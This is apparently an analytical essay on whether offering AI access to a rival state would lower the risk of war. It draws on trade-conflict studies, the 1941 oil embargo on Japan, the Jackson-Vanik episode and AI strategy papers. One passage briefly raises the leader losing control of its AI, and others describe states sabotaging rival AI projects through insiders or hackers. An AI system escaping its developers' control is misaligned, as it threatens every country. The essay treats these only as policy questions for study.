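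Barbieri then combined the two sides' shares, *s*₁ and *s*₂, into three measures:

- Salience is √(*s*₁ × *s*₂), which is high when the relationship matters to both.
- Symmetry is 1 − |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, which is high when it matters to both equally.
- Interdependence is salience multiplied by symmetry.

If two states' trade shares are 40 and 10 per cent, salience is 0.2, symmetry is 0.7 and interdependence, their product, is 0.14. Barbieri found that symmetry reduced the risk of conflict while salience and interdependence tended to raise it. This gives some support to the realist worry about dependence, especially when it is one-sided.

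Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found in 2008 that two countries that trade more with each other are less likely to fight, but that countries that trade more with the rest of the world are more likely to fight, because they depend less on any one partner. The same reasoning suggests that a lagging state with several suppliers of AI would have less to fear from a cut-off, but also less to lose by attacking the leader.

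### The replication by Morelli and Sonno

Morelli and Sonno combined the two effects in a measure they call bilateral dependence, which is the value of two countries' imports from each other divided by their combined total imports. If one country imports 200 in total, including 40 from its partner, and the partner imports 300, including 60 from the first, their bilateral dependence is (40 + 60) ÷ (200 + 300), or 0.2.

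They then repeated the 2008 analysis with this measure in place of the original trade variables. The outcome was whether a pair of countries had a militarised dispute, which can be anything from a display of force to a war. They used trade figures from four years earlier to reduce the risk of mistaking an effect of the dispute for a cause.

| Sample | Observations | Coefficient on bilateral dependence | What else the regression includes |
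|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring countries | 6,596 | −0.265 | Distance |
| Neighbours less than 1,000 km apart | 3,649 | −0.423 | Distance |
| All pairs | 219,697 | −2.544 | Distance, and its interaction with dependence |
| All pairs | 219,697 | −0.918 | The same, plus the year, past wars between the pair, alliances, political regime, colonial ties, trade agreements and other controls |

All four coefficients are negative, so disputes were less common between countries that relied more on each other's goods. The first three are statistically significant at the 1 per cent level and the last at 5 per cent. Morelli and Sonno conclude that the liberal view deserves more credit than Copeland gives it, if researchers measure dependence on a particular partner rather than general openness to trade.

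The sizes of the coefficients are harder to interpret, because they describe changes in the logarithm of the odds of a dispute, not percentage points. The two for all pairs are also not comparable with the two for neighbours, because the regressions for all pairs let the effect of dependence vary with distance. The figures −2.544 and −0.918 apply to an imaginary pair at distance zero. The effect weakens as distance grows and, from the published coefficients, disappears at about 7.2 units of distance in both regressions. If distance is in logarithms of kilometres, as is usual in such models, that is only about 1,300 kilometres, and beyond it more dependence goes with more disputes. The United States and China are over 10,000 kilometres apart, so these regressions give no statistical reason to expect that trade will restrain them. It would also be rash to conclude that trade makes them more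 likely to fight, since most distant pairs of countries are too weak to fight each other at all.

Other results in the same article fit Copeland's theory better. Among neighbouring countries, Morelli and Sonno found more disputes in pairs where only one country had oil and the oil lay close to the border. Bilateral dependence again reduced disputes. Morelli and Sonno suggest that the country without oil has a motive to change the situation, and that its neighbour knows this and becomes afraid.

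They then divided the pairs by how unequally the two countries' exports relied on foreign inputs. Where the two countries were similar, dependence went with fewer disputes (a coefficient of −0.0117) and the oil imbalance had no significant effect. Where they were very unequal, the oil imbalance had a large effect and dependence had no significant one (−0.0049). The difference between the two coefficients on dependence is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance, and they call this analysis preliminary. It is therefore weak evidence that trade keeps the peace only between equals. If that were true, a leading state's offer of access to a lagging one would be less likely to prevent war.

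The dispute data that Morelli and Sonno use, from the Correlates of War project, are also in question. *Replication Data for: The Importance of Correct Measurement* claims that thousands of corrections to the data greatly affect the results of earlier studies, while opponents say that the corrections would change no scientific findings.

Even a reliable negative coefficient would not show that trade is ever large enough to prevent a major war. Gartzke doubts that it is often large enough, because big wars are so expensive that losing trade with one partner adds little to the cost. He estimates that fewer than 4 per cent of pairs of countries since the Second World War have traded enough for the loss to make a fundamental difference.

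### From past trade to AI access

Copeland's cases are good evidence that the mechanism is plausible. In several crises, governments' worries about losing access to materials and markets seem to have helped push them towards war. Even Fordham finds it sensible to think leaders care about future access and may come into conflict over it.

But none of this work can be used to estimate how much an offer of AI access would reduce the risk of war. Copeland did not estimate how much the risk rises when leaders become more pessimistic, and the regressions measure trade in goods, not expectations. They also do not show how much a promise of future supply changes what its recipient expects.

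A better way to use the theory is to ask the same questions about the lagging state that Copeland asked about the great powers he studied. Do its leaders treat access to foreign AI as vital to their security when they talk among themselves? Have they become more hostile when the prospects for access worsened, and more moderate when they improved? A government considering an offer of access would learn more from the answers than from an average across thousands of pairs of countries.

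## What happened when access was cut off, and when it was promised?

The United States was the supplier in two episodes that bear closely on an offer of AI access. In 1941 it cut off oil that Japan's economy and armed forces already relied on, and Japan attacked the United States less than five months later. In 1972 the Nixon administration promised the Soviet Union better trade terms, but Congress attached conditions before the terms took effect. Relations eventually worsened, but the two countries did not go to war.

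### Japan's dependence on American oil

Japan had little oil of its own. Defense Media Network's *The "Noose Around Japan's Neck"* puts the American share of Japan's oil imports at about 80 per cent in 1941, when the United States produced more than 60 per cent of the world's oil. Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025) reports that in the 1930s Japan got 50 per cent of its crude oil from the United States and 25 per cent from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. The estimates cover different years and may count different products, but by either estimate no other supplier could easily have replaced the United States. After the colonial authorities in the Dutch East Indies joined the embargo in 1941, Japan could get the colony's oil only by conquest.

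Being able to import oil did not make Japan peaceful. Japan had taken Manchuria by 1932 and had been fighting a war in China since 1937, partly with American fuel and steel. Its leaders wanted an empire that would supply what they had to buy abroad. Monteiro and Debs recount that in August 1940 the foreign minister, Matsuoka Yosuke, extended the planned sphere of influence to include the Dutch East Indies, Malaya, Burma and even Australia.

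The American government restricted trade with Japan gradually. It ended their 1911 commercial treaty in January 1940, which left it free to single out Japanese trade for restrictions. Records indexed by the State Department's Office of the Historian show that Japan wanted a new treaty, or at least a temporary arrangement. Instead, from July 1940, American firms needed licences to export aviation fuel and high-grade scrap metal to Japan.

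The decision on ordinary oil was harder, and Roosevelt's advisers disagreed. According to CIMSEC, a forum on maritime security, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau, Interior Secretary Harold Ickes and Henry Stimson, soon to be Secretary of War, wanted to stop the sales. Secretary of State Cordell Hull and Joseph Grew, the ambassador in Tokyo, were more cautious. Roosevelt feared that Japan would respond to an embargo by seizing the Dutch East Indies, so he was already reasoning much as Copeland would later expect.

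### The freeze and the final talks

After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Matsuoka wanted Japan to attack the Soviet Union from the east immediately. On 2 July the government decided instead to advance into Southeast Asia, even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Roosevelt knew of the argument in Tokyo. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser quotes him as calling it "a real drag-down and knock-out fight". Japanese forces began moving into southern French Indochina on 24 July, and the United States froze Japanese assets two days later.

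Oil sales were still legal under the freeze, because Japanese buyers could apply for licences to pay with their frozen dollars. But Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, held up the approvals (*When Dialogue Became Distraction*, on the blog Friar Musings), and the freeze became an oil embargo. Some historians blame the embargo partly on officials who went further than the president intended, but Vasquez and Owsiak (2025) conclude that Roosevelt knew what Acheson was doing.

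Japan expected its fuel oil to run out in two years. At a steady rate of use, almost a fifth of it would have been gone by 7 December, when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Every month of negotiation therefore left the navy with less fuel for a war if the talks failed. An embargo on a product that can be stockpiled limits the time available for diplomacy, even if neither government sets a deadline.

According to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*, Japan offered to begin leaving Indochina if American oil returned and if it could make peace with China without American interference. The United States wanted Japan to leave China and Indochina and to reconsider its alliance with Germany and Italy. American officials also considered a *modus vivendi*, a temporary deal that would have postponed the larger dispute. Vasquez and Owsiak call it the only serious American attempt to avoid war,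 and think Roosevelt supported it because it would have given him more time to prepare. The administration dropped the idea in late November. By Copeland's account, Japan then moved decisively towards war, after three rounds of talks had failed to restore the oil.

### Why did Roosevelt not restore the oil?

In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, Copeland answers that Japan would have used the oil to attack the Soviet Union, dividing Soviet forces just when they were needed to stop Hitler from dominating Europe and Asia. In Richard Maass's summary of Copeland's account, the talks failed because Japan would not commit to leaving the Soviet Union alone. Copeland also argues that Roosevelt kept the sanctions knowing they would draw Japan south and into war with the United States.

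Vasquez and Owsiak think Roosevelt instead wanted war with Japan as a way into the war in Europe. Defense Media Network argues nearly the opposite, that he wanted to avoid fighting Japan for as long as possible because his forces were too weak for a war in two oceans. Others stress American support for China. That motive is hard to separate from concern for the Soviet Union, because American officials believed Chinese resistance was keeping Japanese troops away from Siberia.

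The timing gives Copeland some support. The United States had sold Japan oil through four years of war in China and stopped only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, which made a Japanese attack on the Soviets much more dangerous. But Japan moved into Indochina in the same weeks, threatening British and Dutch colonies, so the timing cannot show which danger mattered more to Roosevelt.

If Copeland is right, a better American promise would not have solved the problem. Even if Japan had fully believed that Roosevelt was willing to trade, he could still have refused to supply oil, because he had no reason to believe that Japan would keep a commitment to use it peacefully. Such a commitment would also have been hard to enforce, because oil supplied for factories and merchant ships would have freed Japan's other oil for an invasion. A leading state would have the same reason to refuse AI access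 if it thought the lagging state would use the AI against a third country.

### Would the oil have kept the peace?

In the roundtable, Patrick Shea doubts that trade expectations affected the chance of war at all. He argues that if the United States had restored the oil supply, Japan would probably have attacked the Soviet Union, and the United States would probably have mobilised against Japan. Copeland concedes that Japan was determined to attack either north or south. He says he set out to explain why Japan fought the United States, which had a much stronger economy and which Japan could have avoided fighting.

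This concession matters a great deal to anyone using the case to design an offer of access. Restoring Japan's oil supply might have prevented the attack on Pearl Harbor but still led to a large war, perhaps one that left Germany in control of the Soviet Union. A supplier that judges an offer only by whether it prevents an attack on itself would miss this risk.

Shea also points out that the embargo partly worked. Japan became less threatening towards the Soviet Union and returned to negotiations, which he thinks fits the liberal view that trade lets states signal their resolve. Vasquez and Owsiak describe Pearl Harbor as a case of coercion that worked too well. These readings are compatible, because the embargo could persuade Japan's leaders both that the United States would defend the Soviet Union and that they had to take the oil in Southeast Asia.

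Benjamin Fordham thinks the removal of Japanese moderates before 1941 may also help explain the war. In his view, the men who remained cared so much about Japan's position as a great power that they accepted a war many of them expected to lose. Other leaders might have chosen differently. Copeland replies that military hotheads never took control of the state in 1941, and that the Emperor and his civilian and military leaders accepted war as the lesser of two evils. He also denies that Japan's moderation in the 1920s owed much to democracy or to more reasonable politicians.

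Both may be right about different parts of the decision. The loss of oil explains why leaders who had negotiated for months felt they had to choose by the end of 1941, but not why they found the American terms unacceptable. Leaving China would have humiliated the army and meant abandoning a decade of expansion, and a government with different members might have accepted that to get the oil back. Fordham adds that the United States was using its position as the less dependent partner to demand concessions, so Japan's leaders had to judge what they would give up for access as well as their chance of keeping it.

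Monteiro and Debs explain the choice by Japan's weakness. In 1940 its economy was 23 per cent the size of the American economy, up from 15 per cent in 1929. We would normally expect a rising state to wait, but they argue that Japan could not turn its growth into security while the United States controlled the resources it needed. Copeland similarly argues that the United States and the Soviet Union, which had plenty of oil, would have outgrown Japan while it recovered from an embargo. Japan's growth up to 1940 was therefore a poor guide to its future without American oil.

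### The promise to the Soviet Union

Three decades later, the United States used the prospect of trade to improve relations with the Soviet Union during détente, the easing of tension between the two superpowers in the early 1970s. Trade was a major part of the agenda when President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met in Moscow in May 1972, and officials on both sides talked of contracts worth billions of dollars, according to a later Los Angeles Times article, *U.S.-Soviet Trade Expectations Fade*. The two governments agreed on a package of economic measures that October.

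Soviet leaders wanted American credits and most-favoured-nation treatment from the trade deal, according to *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, an encyclopedia entry. Most-favoured-nation treatment would have let Soviet goods enter the United States at the same tariff rates as goods from most other countries. Nixon could sign an agreement, but he needed Congress to change the tariff law.

Opposition to the trade benefits grew from a Soviet policy unrelated to trade. In August 1972 the Soviet government began charging educated emigrants very high fees, supposedly to repay the cost of their education. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed an amendment to withhold the benefits unless the Soviet Union allowed freer emigration, especially for Jews. Congressional Research Service's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* presents the amendment as a response to Soviet emigration policy in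 general and to the fees in particular. Trade with the Soviet Union had also become less popular in the United States because huge Soviet grain purchases in the summer of 1972 had helped raise American food prices.

Henry Kissinger, who ran foreign policy under Nixon and his successor Gerald Ford, had his own theory about tying trade to politics, which he called linkage. Yungblyud and Ilyin (2023) trace the idea through official documents of the period. Kissinger meant to adjust the terms himself in response to Soviet foreign policy, while Jackson wanted a condition about Soviet domestic policy written into American law so that diplomats could not bargain it away.

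The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the American documents says that Kissinger had to negotiate with Jackson as well as with the Soviet Union. In October 1974 Kissinger and Jackson reached an informal compromise through an exchange of letters. Within days the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, gave Kissinger a letter disputing the compromise. The Soviet government published Gromyko's letter while Congress was still debating the bill. The Soviet ambassador told Kissinger that the bill interfered in his country's internal affairs and treated it worse than in 1972.

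The Trade Act, including the amendment, became law on 3 January 1975. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes a letter of 9 January in which Ford assured Brezhnev that his administration would keep working with him for a peaceful and cooperative world order. On 14 January the American government announced that the Soviet Union would not accept trade on these terms. Leading members of Congress expressed surprise, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's report *Soviet Government Cancels Trade Agreement with the U.S* (1975).

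JTA's *Jackson Reaffirms Justification for Linking U.S.-Soviet Trade with Russian Emigration Practices* reports that Jackson defended the law by saying it included safeguards to deny the Soviet Union the benefits if it acted in bad faith. The safeguards made the offer easier for Congress to accept but less valuable to the Soviet Union, which would have had to satisfy American politicians repeatedly to keep the benefits. The Soviet government let more than 250,000 Jews emigrate during the 1970s, but it would not accept a foreign law that made their departure a condition of trade.

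The amendment may not have been the only reason for the rejection. In JTA's *Jewish Leaders Dismayed*, leaders of American Jewish organisations also pointed to a limit on credits from the Export-Import Bank, the short duration of the Trade Act and politics inside the Kremlin. Some had campaigned for the amendment, so they had an interest in finding other causes. But the credit limit would have mattered to a government that wanted to buy American machinery and had few dollars to pay for it. If so, Congress made the offer less valuable as well as less certain.

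### Did the broken promise end détente?

Copeland argues that the struggle in Congress from 1972 to 1974 undermined Soviet hopes of trade and led to a new round of the Cold War. The case fits his theory because the Soviet leaders were responding to politics in another country. It also shows why they could not rely on an American president, even a sincere one. Nixon and Ford both seem to have wanted the agreement, but neither could deliver it on the terms the Soviet Union had expected.

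But détente continued after January 1975. Ford and Brezhnev met again at Helsinki that August, and their governments negotiated over grain and oil later in the year, as the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XVI, Soviet Union* (2012) documents. If Soviet moderation had depended mainly on the trade agreement, we would expect a sharper break in relations.

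Other explanations of détente give trade a smaller role. The two governments had also agreed to limit nuclear weapons, which both had reason to do even without trade. *A Personal Affair* (Paulauskas, 2006) examines how leaders used personal relationships with their adversaries. Nixon's resignation in 1974 would have disrupted those relationships. *Soviet Overreach, 1973–1979* attributes much of détente's decline to Brezhnev's poor health and fading interest, which left foreign policy to bureaucratic and ideological pressures. A more attractive trade deal could have done little about these problems.

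The Soviet reaction was also milder than Japan's because the Soviet Union had less to lose. It had not reorganised its economy around American trade, and it had its own oil. In Copeland's example, Japan faced a drop in GDP from 110 to 85, while the Soviet Union only missed a rise from 100 to 110. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that failing to deliver promised access is less dangerous than withdrawing access a state has come to depend on.

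The Soviet Union also hedged by stealing Western technology, which did it far less harm than war would have. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a history of Western export controls, a senior official in the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The history also reports a US Defense Department calculation that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

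Legal access carried risks for the supplier too. During détente, the Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings. The machines probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. Soviet units that invaded Afghanistan in 1979 used trucks from a factory with Western equipment. These cases strengthened American critics of the trade, and Presidents Carter and Reagan later restricted exports in response to Soviet conduct at home and abroad. Exporters complained that they could not plan around this "light switch" diplomacy.

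### Trade hopes and the end of the Cold War

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, and the Cold War ended within six years. Copeland, who wrote a 1999 article on the subject in *Security Studies*, treats hopes of trade as a reason for Soviet moderation both in this period and in the early 1970s. Soviet officials did want more trade. TIME reported that Gorbachev complained to visiting American executives about laws that linked trade to politics. The Los Angeles Times' *Despite Glad-Handing, U.S. Executives Wary of Expanded Soviet Trade* reported that Soviet officials were still asking for a trade agreement and the repeal of the Jackson-Vanik amendment in 1988.

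It is less clear that Soviet leaders had good reason to expect a change in American policy. TIME put a year's trade between the two countries at only $3.9 billion, mostly American grain. In January 1986 the Los Angeles Times described trade as almost an afterthought at the first summit between Gorbachev and Reagan, in contrast to 1972. One American quoted in 1988 said there was a lot of talk but not much of a deal. Low trade does not contradict Copeland, since his theory depends on what leaders expect. But the case would need evidence that Gorbachev expected repeal, rather than just hoped for it, and made concessions partly for that reason.

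The political scientist William Wohlforth offers a simpler explanation, which Trachtenberg discusses in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*. Soviet leaders saw that their economy was falling behind and could no longer afford the rivalry, and new ideas about policy began to reach the top in 1982–83. The historian Mark Kramer objected that records of Politburo meetings show similar worries as early as 1980, yet Brezhnev and his next two successors did not change course as Gorbachev did. This objection is also a problem for Copeland, because the Soviet need for Western technology predated Gorbachev too. Something about Gorbachev himself, such as his ideas about security, seems necessary to explain why he responded to decline with concessions. Others credit pressure from Reagan with strengthening the reformers.

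Whichever explanation is right, the Soviet Union was a declining great power with poor access to its rival's technology, and it did not start a preventive war. Nuclear weapons are an obvious reason, since a war with the United States could have destroyed everything Soviet leaders hoped to save. The Soviet case is therefore a closer guide than Japan's to how a nuclear-armed lagging state might respond to losing AI access. It is still imperfect, because the Soviet Union never depended on American technology the way Japan depended on American oil.

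### Who could withdraw access, and how fast?

| | Japan, 1941 | Soviet Union, 1972–75 |
|---|---|---|
| What was at stake | Oil that Japan already relied on | Lower tariffs and credits that it had not yet received |
| Who could stop it | The president, and officials who issued licences | Congress |
| How fast | The freeze came two days after the move into Indochina began | 27 months passed between the October 1972 package and the rejection |
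| How fast access could return | Within weeks, if officials approved licences | Only after Congress changed the law or the Soviet Union met its terms |
| What else the rival feared | Defeat in China, being outgrown by its rivals, losing its place as a great power | Nuclear war, economic decline, foreign interference |

Executive control let Roosevelt cut off Japan quickly, and would have let him restore the oil quickly if Japan had met his terms. That possibility kept Japan negotiating into November. Legislation was slower both to impose restrictions and to lift them. The Jackson-Vanik amendment applied to Russia until 2012, more than two decades after the Soviet Union collapsed and long after Jews could leave freely. A later president who wanted to reward Soviet moderation with normal trade had to work around a law written for an earlier dispute.

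The same slowness could protect a promise that the legislature had made. Soviet leaders had an agreement with the executive but needed Congress to complete it, so each further vote put it at risk. If Congress had already granted the benefits without an expiry date, Jackson would have needed a majority to take them away.

Access can also fail without any government deciding to withdraw it. Monteiro and Debs write that Germany borrowed 27 billion marks from private American lenders between 1921 and 1931, more than the 19.1 billion it had to pay in reparations for the First World War. American interest rates rose from late 1928, the stock market crashed the next year, and the loans stopped. German industry collapsed and unemployment soared. The Nazi Party used this to argue for self-sufficiency and expansion. A promise by the American government not to cut off Germany would not have kept private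 banks lending.

Japan and the Soviet Union also had fears beyond trade, which limited what trade could achieve. Japan would not have won its war in China just by getting its oil back, nor would lower tariffs have protected the Soviet Union from American missiles. Japan's fears about oil and its position in Asia reinforced each other, because the United States would restore the oil only if Japan gave up territory that its leaders thought they needed. Soviet leaders could refuse the trade agreement and still negotiate over nuclear weapons, which threatened them more.

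## Would access remove the fear that could drive a war over AI?

A lagging state might fear that it will be shut out of the growth AI brings and decline as a result, or that the leader will use AI to coerce or destroy it. Copeland's theory is about the economic fear. An offer of access could remove that fear but leave the military one just as strong, because the leader could keep supplying its rival with AI while building weapons to use against it.

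### Falling behind in growth

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that AI turns capital into labour. A state with enough chips could run many AI agents that do the work of skilled employees, so its power would depend less on its population and more on its chips and the quality of its AI. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, adds that the first countries to develop such AI may take an outsized share of the gains and make it harder for others to catch up.

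Access might slow the decline of a lagging state that worries about relative power, but not stop it. In an invented example, two states start with economies of the same size, and AI raises the leader's growth to 8 per cent a year. The lagging state grows by 3 per cent a year without access and by 6 per cent with it. After 15 years its economy would be 49 per cent of the size of the leader's without access and 76 per cent with it. With access, it would decline relative to the leader by about 2 per cent a year instead of nearly 5, and in Powell's analysis a slow decline is less dangerous than a fast one.

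Nobody knows how much AI will affect growth. Clare and colleagues report that some economists expect AI to raise growth only modestly, while others think governments should plan for automation that transforms their economies within a decade. If the modest forecasts are right, a lagging state would lose little growth by being excluded, so an offer of access would be worth little to it.

### Coercion while access continues

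Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with what they call subnuclear dominance could subdue its adversaries, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. It might, for example, have a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's power grid and water supply. A state with a strategic monopoly, which is close to a decisive strategic advantage, could also prevent nuclear retaliation.

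The leader could gain either advantage without breaking a promise of access. If it signed a thirty-year contract to supply AI and honoured every clause, the dependent state in Copeland's example would be certain that trade would continue, and would expect to keep its full 110 units of GDP. But if the leader learned to track that state's submarines in the tenth year, the state would still have the 110 units and could no longer rely on its nuclear deterrent. Richard Maass's point that trade cannot remove a fear of a rival's weapons applies especially strongly here.

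The lagging state may see the seller as part of the leader's armed forces. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. These writers consistently treated the company's achievements as part of American state power. A government that thinks this way might see a better commercial model as evidence of a growing military threat, even while its own firms used the model.

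Economic access would still ease the military fear a little, since a richer state can afford more submarines, better air defences and more AI researchers. But this takes years, and the leader's AI might advance much faster. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a developer that builds an AI able to do world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, then runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A few extra percentage points of economic growth would not let the lagging state keep up. The leader could also keep the research system for itself while selling older models abroad.

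Hendrycks and his co-authors also warn that the leader might lose control of its AI, which would threaten every country even if the leader had friendly intentions. Being allowed to buy the project's products would not reassure a government worried about this. Such a government would want the leader to slow the project down or let foreigners inspect it.

### Could access narrow the military gap?

Some kinds of access would directly ease the military fear. A state with its own copy of the leader's model and enough chips to run it could use the model to find weaknesses in its networks, improve its weapons and speed up its AI research. The leader's advantage would then be smaller and might not last as long.

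Patell and Guest argue that a rival's doubts make it easier to reassure. An offer of access could strengthen or weaken those doubts, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Suppose a lagging government sees a 50 per cent chance that dominance is possible, a 40 per cent chance that the leader will achieve it if it is possible, and a 25 per cent chance that a dominant leader will try to destroy its rivals. Multiplying these gives a 5 per cent chance of disaster.

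| What the leader offers | Chance that it achieves dominance, if dominance is possible | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 5% |
| Chips and weights that keep the lagging state close behind | 20% | 2.5% |
| Hosted models for business use | 40% | 5% |
| Hosted models that drive the lagging state's own developers out of business | 60% | 7.5% |

Hosted models might therefore raise incomes in the lagging state but leave it more exposed. The offer might persuade its leaders that the leading state means well, which would lower the 25 per cent. But a leading state with aggressive plans would have reason to make the same offer, because it would keep its rival passive in the meantime.

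Patell and Guest also point out that a rival may expect any dominance to be temporary, and so need reassurance only until it catches up. If access helped the rival catch up sooner, it would have to rely on the leader's goodwill for less time.

Using the leader's models could also correct mistaken beliefs. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments might both expect to win a war. They add that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. A lagging state whose engineers worked with the leader's models every day would have a better idea of how capable those models were. But it would learn nothing about the models the leader kept secret, which would worry its generals most.

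Clare and colleagues cite game-theoretic work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which narrowing the gap by sharing technology can make a race more intense. A state hopelessly behind may not bother to compete, but one only slightly behind may see a chance of winning. A transfer that reassured the lagging state could also alarm the leader, which would have given up part of its lead and gained a more determined competitor.

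### How likely is a preventive attack?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to disable any project that seems close to a strategic monopoly. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. A rival would begin by spying on the project. It might then use insiders or hackers to secretly sabotage a model's training, openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb the site. They argue that building everything underground would take three to five times as long, cost several hundred billion dollars, and still leave the project vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

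"Superintelligence Strategy" presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as the situation the AI powers are already in. To show that people are tempted to act before their chance to do so passes, it cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and the United States' serious consideration of crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. The examples are good evidence that frightened people think about preventive attacks, but they also show that a government decided against one.

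Burdette and Demelash of RAND, an American policy research organisation, are more sceptical. Their paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the variables that shape the risk of preventive war and applies them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. Patell and Guest place this paper at the low extreme of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme. According to the newsletter Import AI, which discussed a revised version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the danger depends on whether people believe in powerful AI, so advisers who explain to governments how much AI could change the world might make leaders more willing to attack.

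Another RAND researcher's essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threats behind MAIM are not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Their intelligence about each other's progress would also probably be too poor to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack. A model that is slightly better at AI research than the last one looks much like ordinary progress, so it is harder to recognise as a threat than a missile on a launch pad.

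Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would risk nuclear war to stop a rival's AI programme, but they don't rule it out. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a programme, and it is hard to picture a government risking nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. This would be most likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

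The missile crisis is an imperfect parallel, since American leaders had photographs of the missiles and a clear demand to make. People disagree about whether the Chinese government would have similar evidence about an American AI project. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that American security will be too weak to stop China from following technical developments inside US projects. But it notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that the current kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If the Chinese government shared that scepticism, even good intelligence about US projects would not alarm it.

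Experts also disagree about what the danger would be. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, includes debate over whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive capabilities to many more actors. If it mainly helped terrorists and small states, the leading and lagging states would have common enemies and less reason to attack each other.

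Some of the disagreement comes from treating sabotage and war as the same act. Hendrycks and his co-authors mostly predict sabotage, and think physical attacks on data centres are probably unnecessary. Their RAND critics mostly doubt that a government would start a war. Both could be right, because a state could corrupt its rival's software without starting a war. But covert sabotage could lead to open war if the victim discovered it and retaliated. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of war as high in a world where mutual threats of sabotage hold AI back. They also rate it as high if the American government runs a project to control AI development worldwide, and as medium in a world much like today's. Both researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI, and their ratings are judgements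 without probabilities attached.

War over AI seems unlikely while most political leaders regard dominance through AI as speculative, so an offer of access made then would have little risk to reduce. If the leading state were visibly close to dominance, the risk of war would be much higher, but commercial access would do little about the dominance its rival feared. An offer is most likely to matter between these situations, when the lagging state has begun to worry about the leading state's AI but is still unsure what that state can do or intends.

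Access might also affect what the lagging state chose to attack. If its banks and hospitals ran on models hosted in the leader's data centres, destroying those centres would hurt it too. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish data centres that run everyday services from those that house destabilising projects, so that attackers spare the former. Separating the two would protect ordinary users, but the lagging state could sabotage the leader's military project without directly interrupting its own service, although it would still have to expect the leader to cut off its access afterwards.

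### What do supporters of sharing promise?

In their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Clare and colleagues argue that sharing the benefits of AI would make losing the race less damaging. A state that expected a good share of the benefits whoever won would have less reason to take risks to win. It might do better to spend less on its own AI and accept the shared benefits than to gamble on a winner-takes-all contest. Like Copeland's reasoning about trade, this argument depends on the recipient believing that the benefits will keep coming.

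The report discusses rivals mainly in a scenario where the United States is already extremely dominant in AI. The American government might then give competitors restricted and conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would be safe. Shared AI could protect their economic interests, but their security would depend on how the United States used its military power, however much AI it shared.

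Timing is also a problem, because a preventive war happens before the leader becomes dominant. Benefits that arrive afterwards can prevent one only if the rival believes years in advance that they will come. Clare and colleagues warn that programmes for competing states would face greater political and security difficulties than programmes for poorer countries.

O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, modelled Chips for Peace on "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower promised to spread the civilian benefits of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits and work together to stop outsiders from undermining the arrangement. The benefits might include cheap access to models, computing power reserved for running them, help in adapting them to local needs, or cash. These benefits would compensate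 members for the burden of regulation, and a member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to advanced hardware and software.

The proposal addresses the economic fear for members, but it could worsen the military fear for a rival left outside, because the members would coordinate to keep that rival from building, buying or stealing high-risk models. O'Keefe does not decide whether only democracies should be allowed to join. He says that if China built an independent chip industry, the arrangement would be seriously weakened unless China was admitted. Such an industry would therefore strengthen China's claim to membership while reducing its need for the members' chips.

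Many sharing proposals are not about rivals. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, are concerned that AI will leave out billions of people, especially in Global Majority countries (most of Africa, Asia and Latin America). These countries have good reason to fear exclusion, but they are in no position to fight the United States over it. Even if sharing helped them, that would be little evidence that it could restrain a nuclear-armed competitor.

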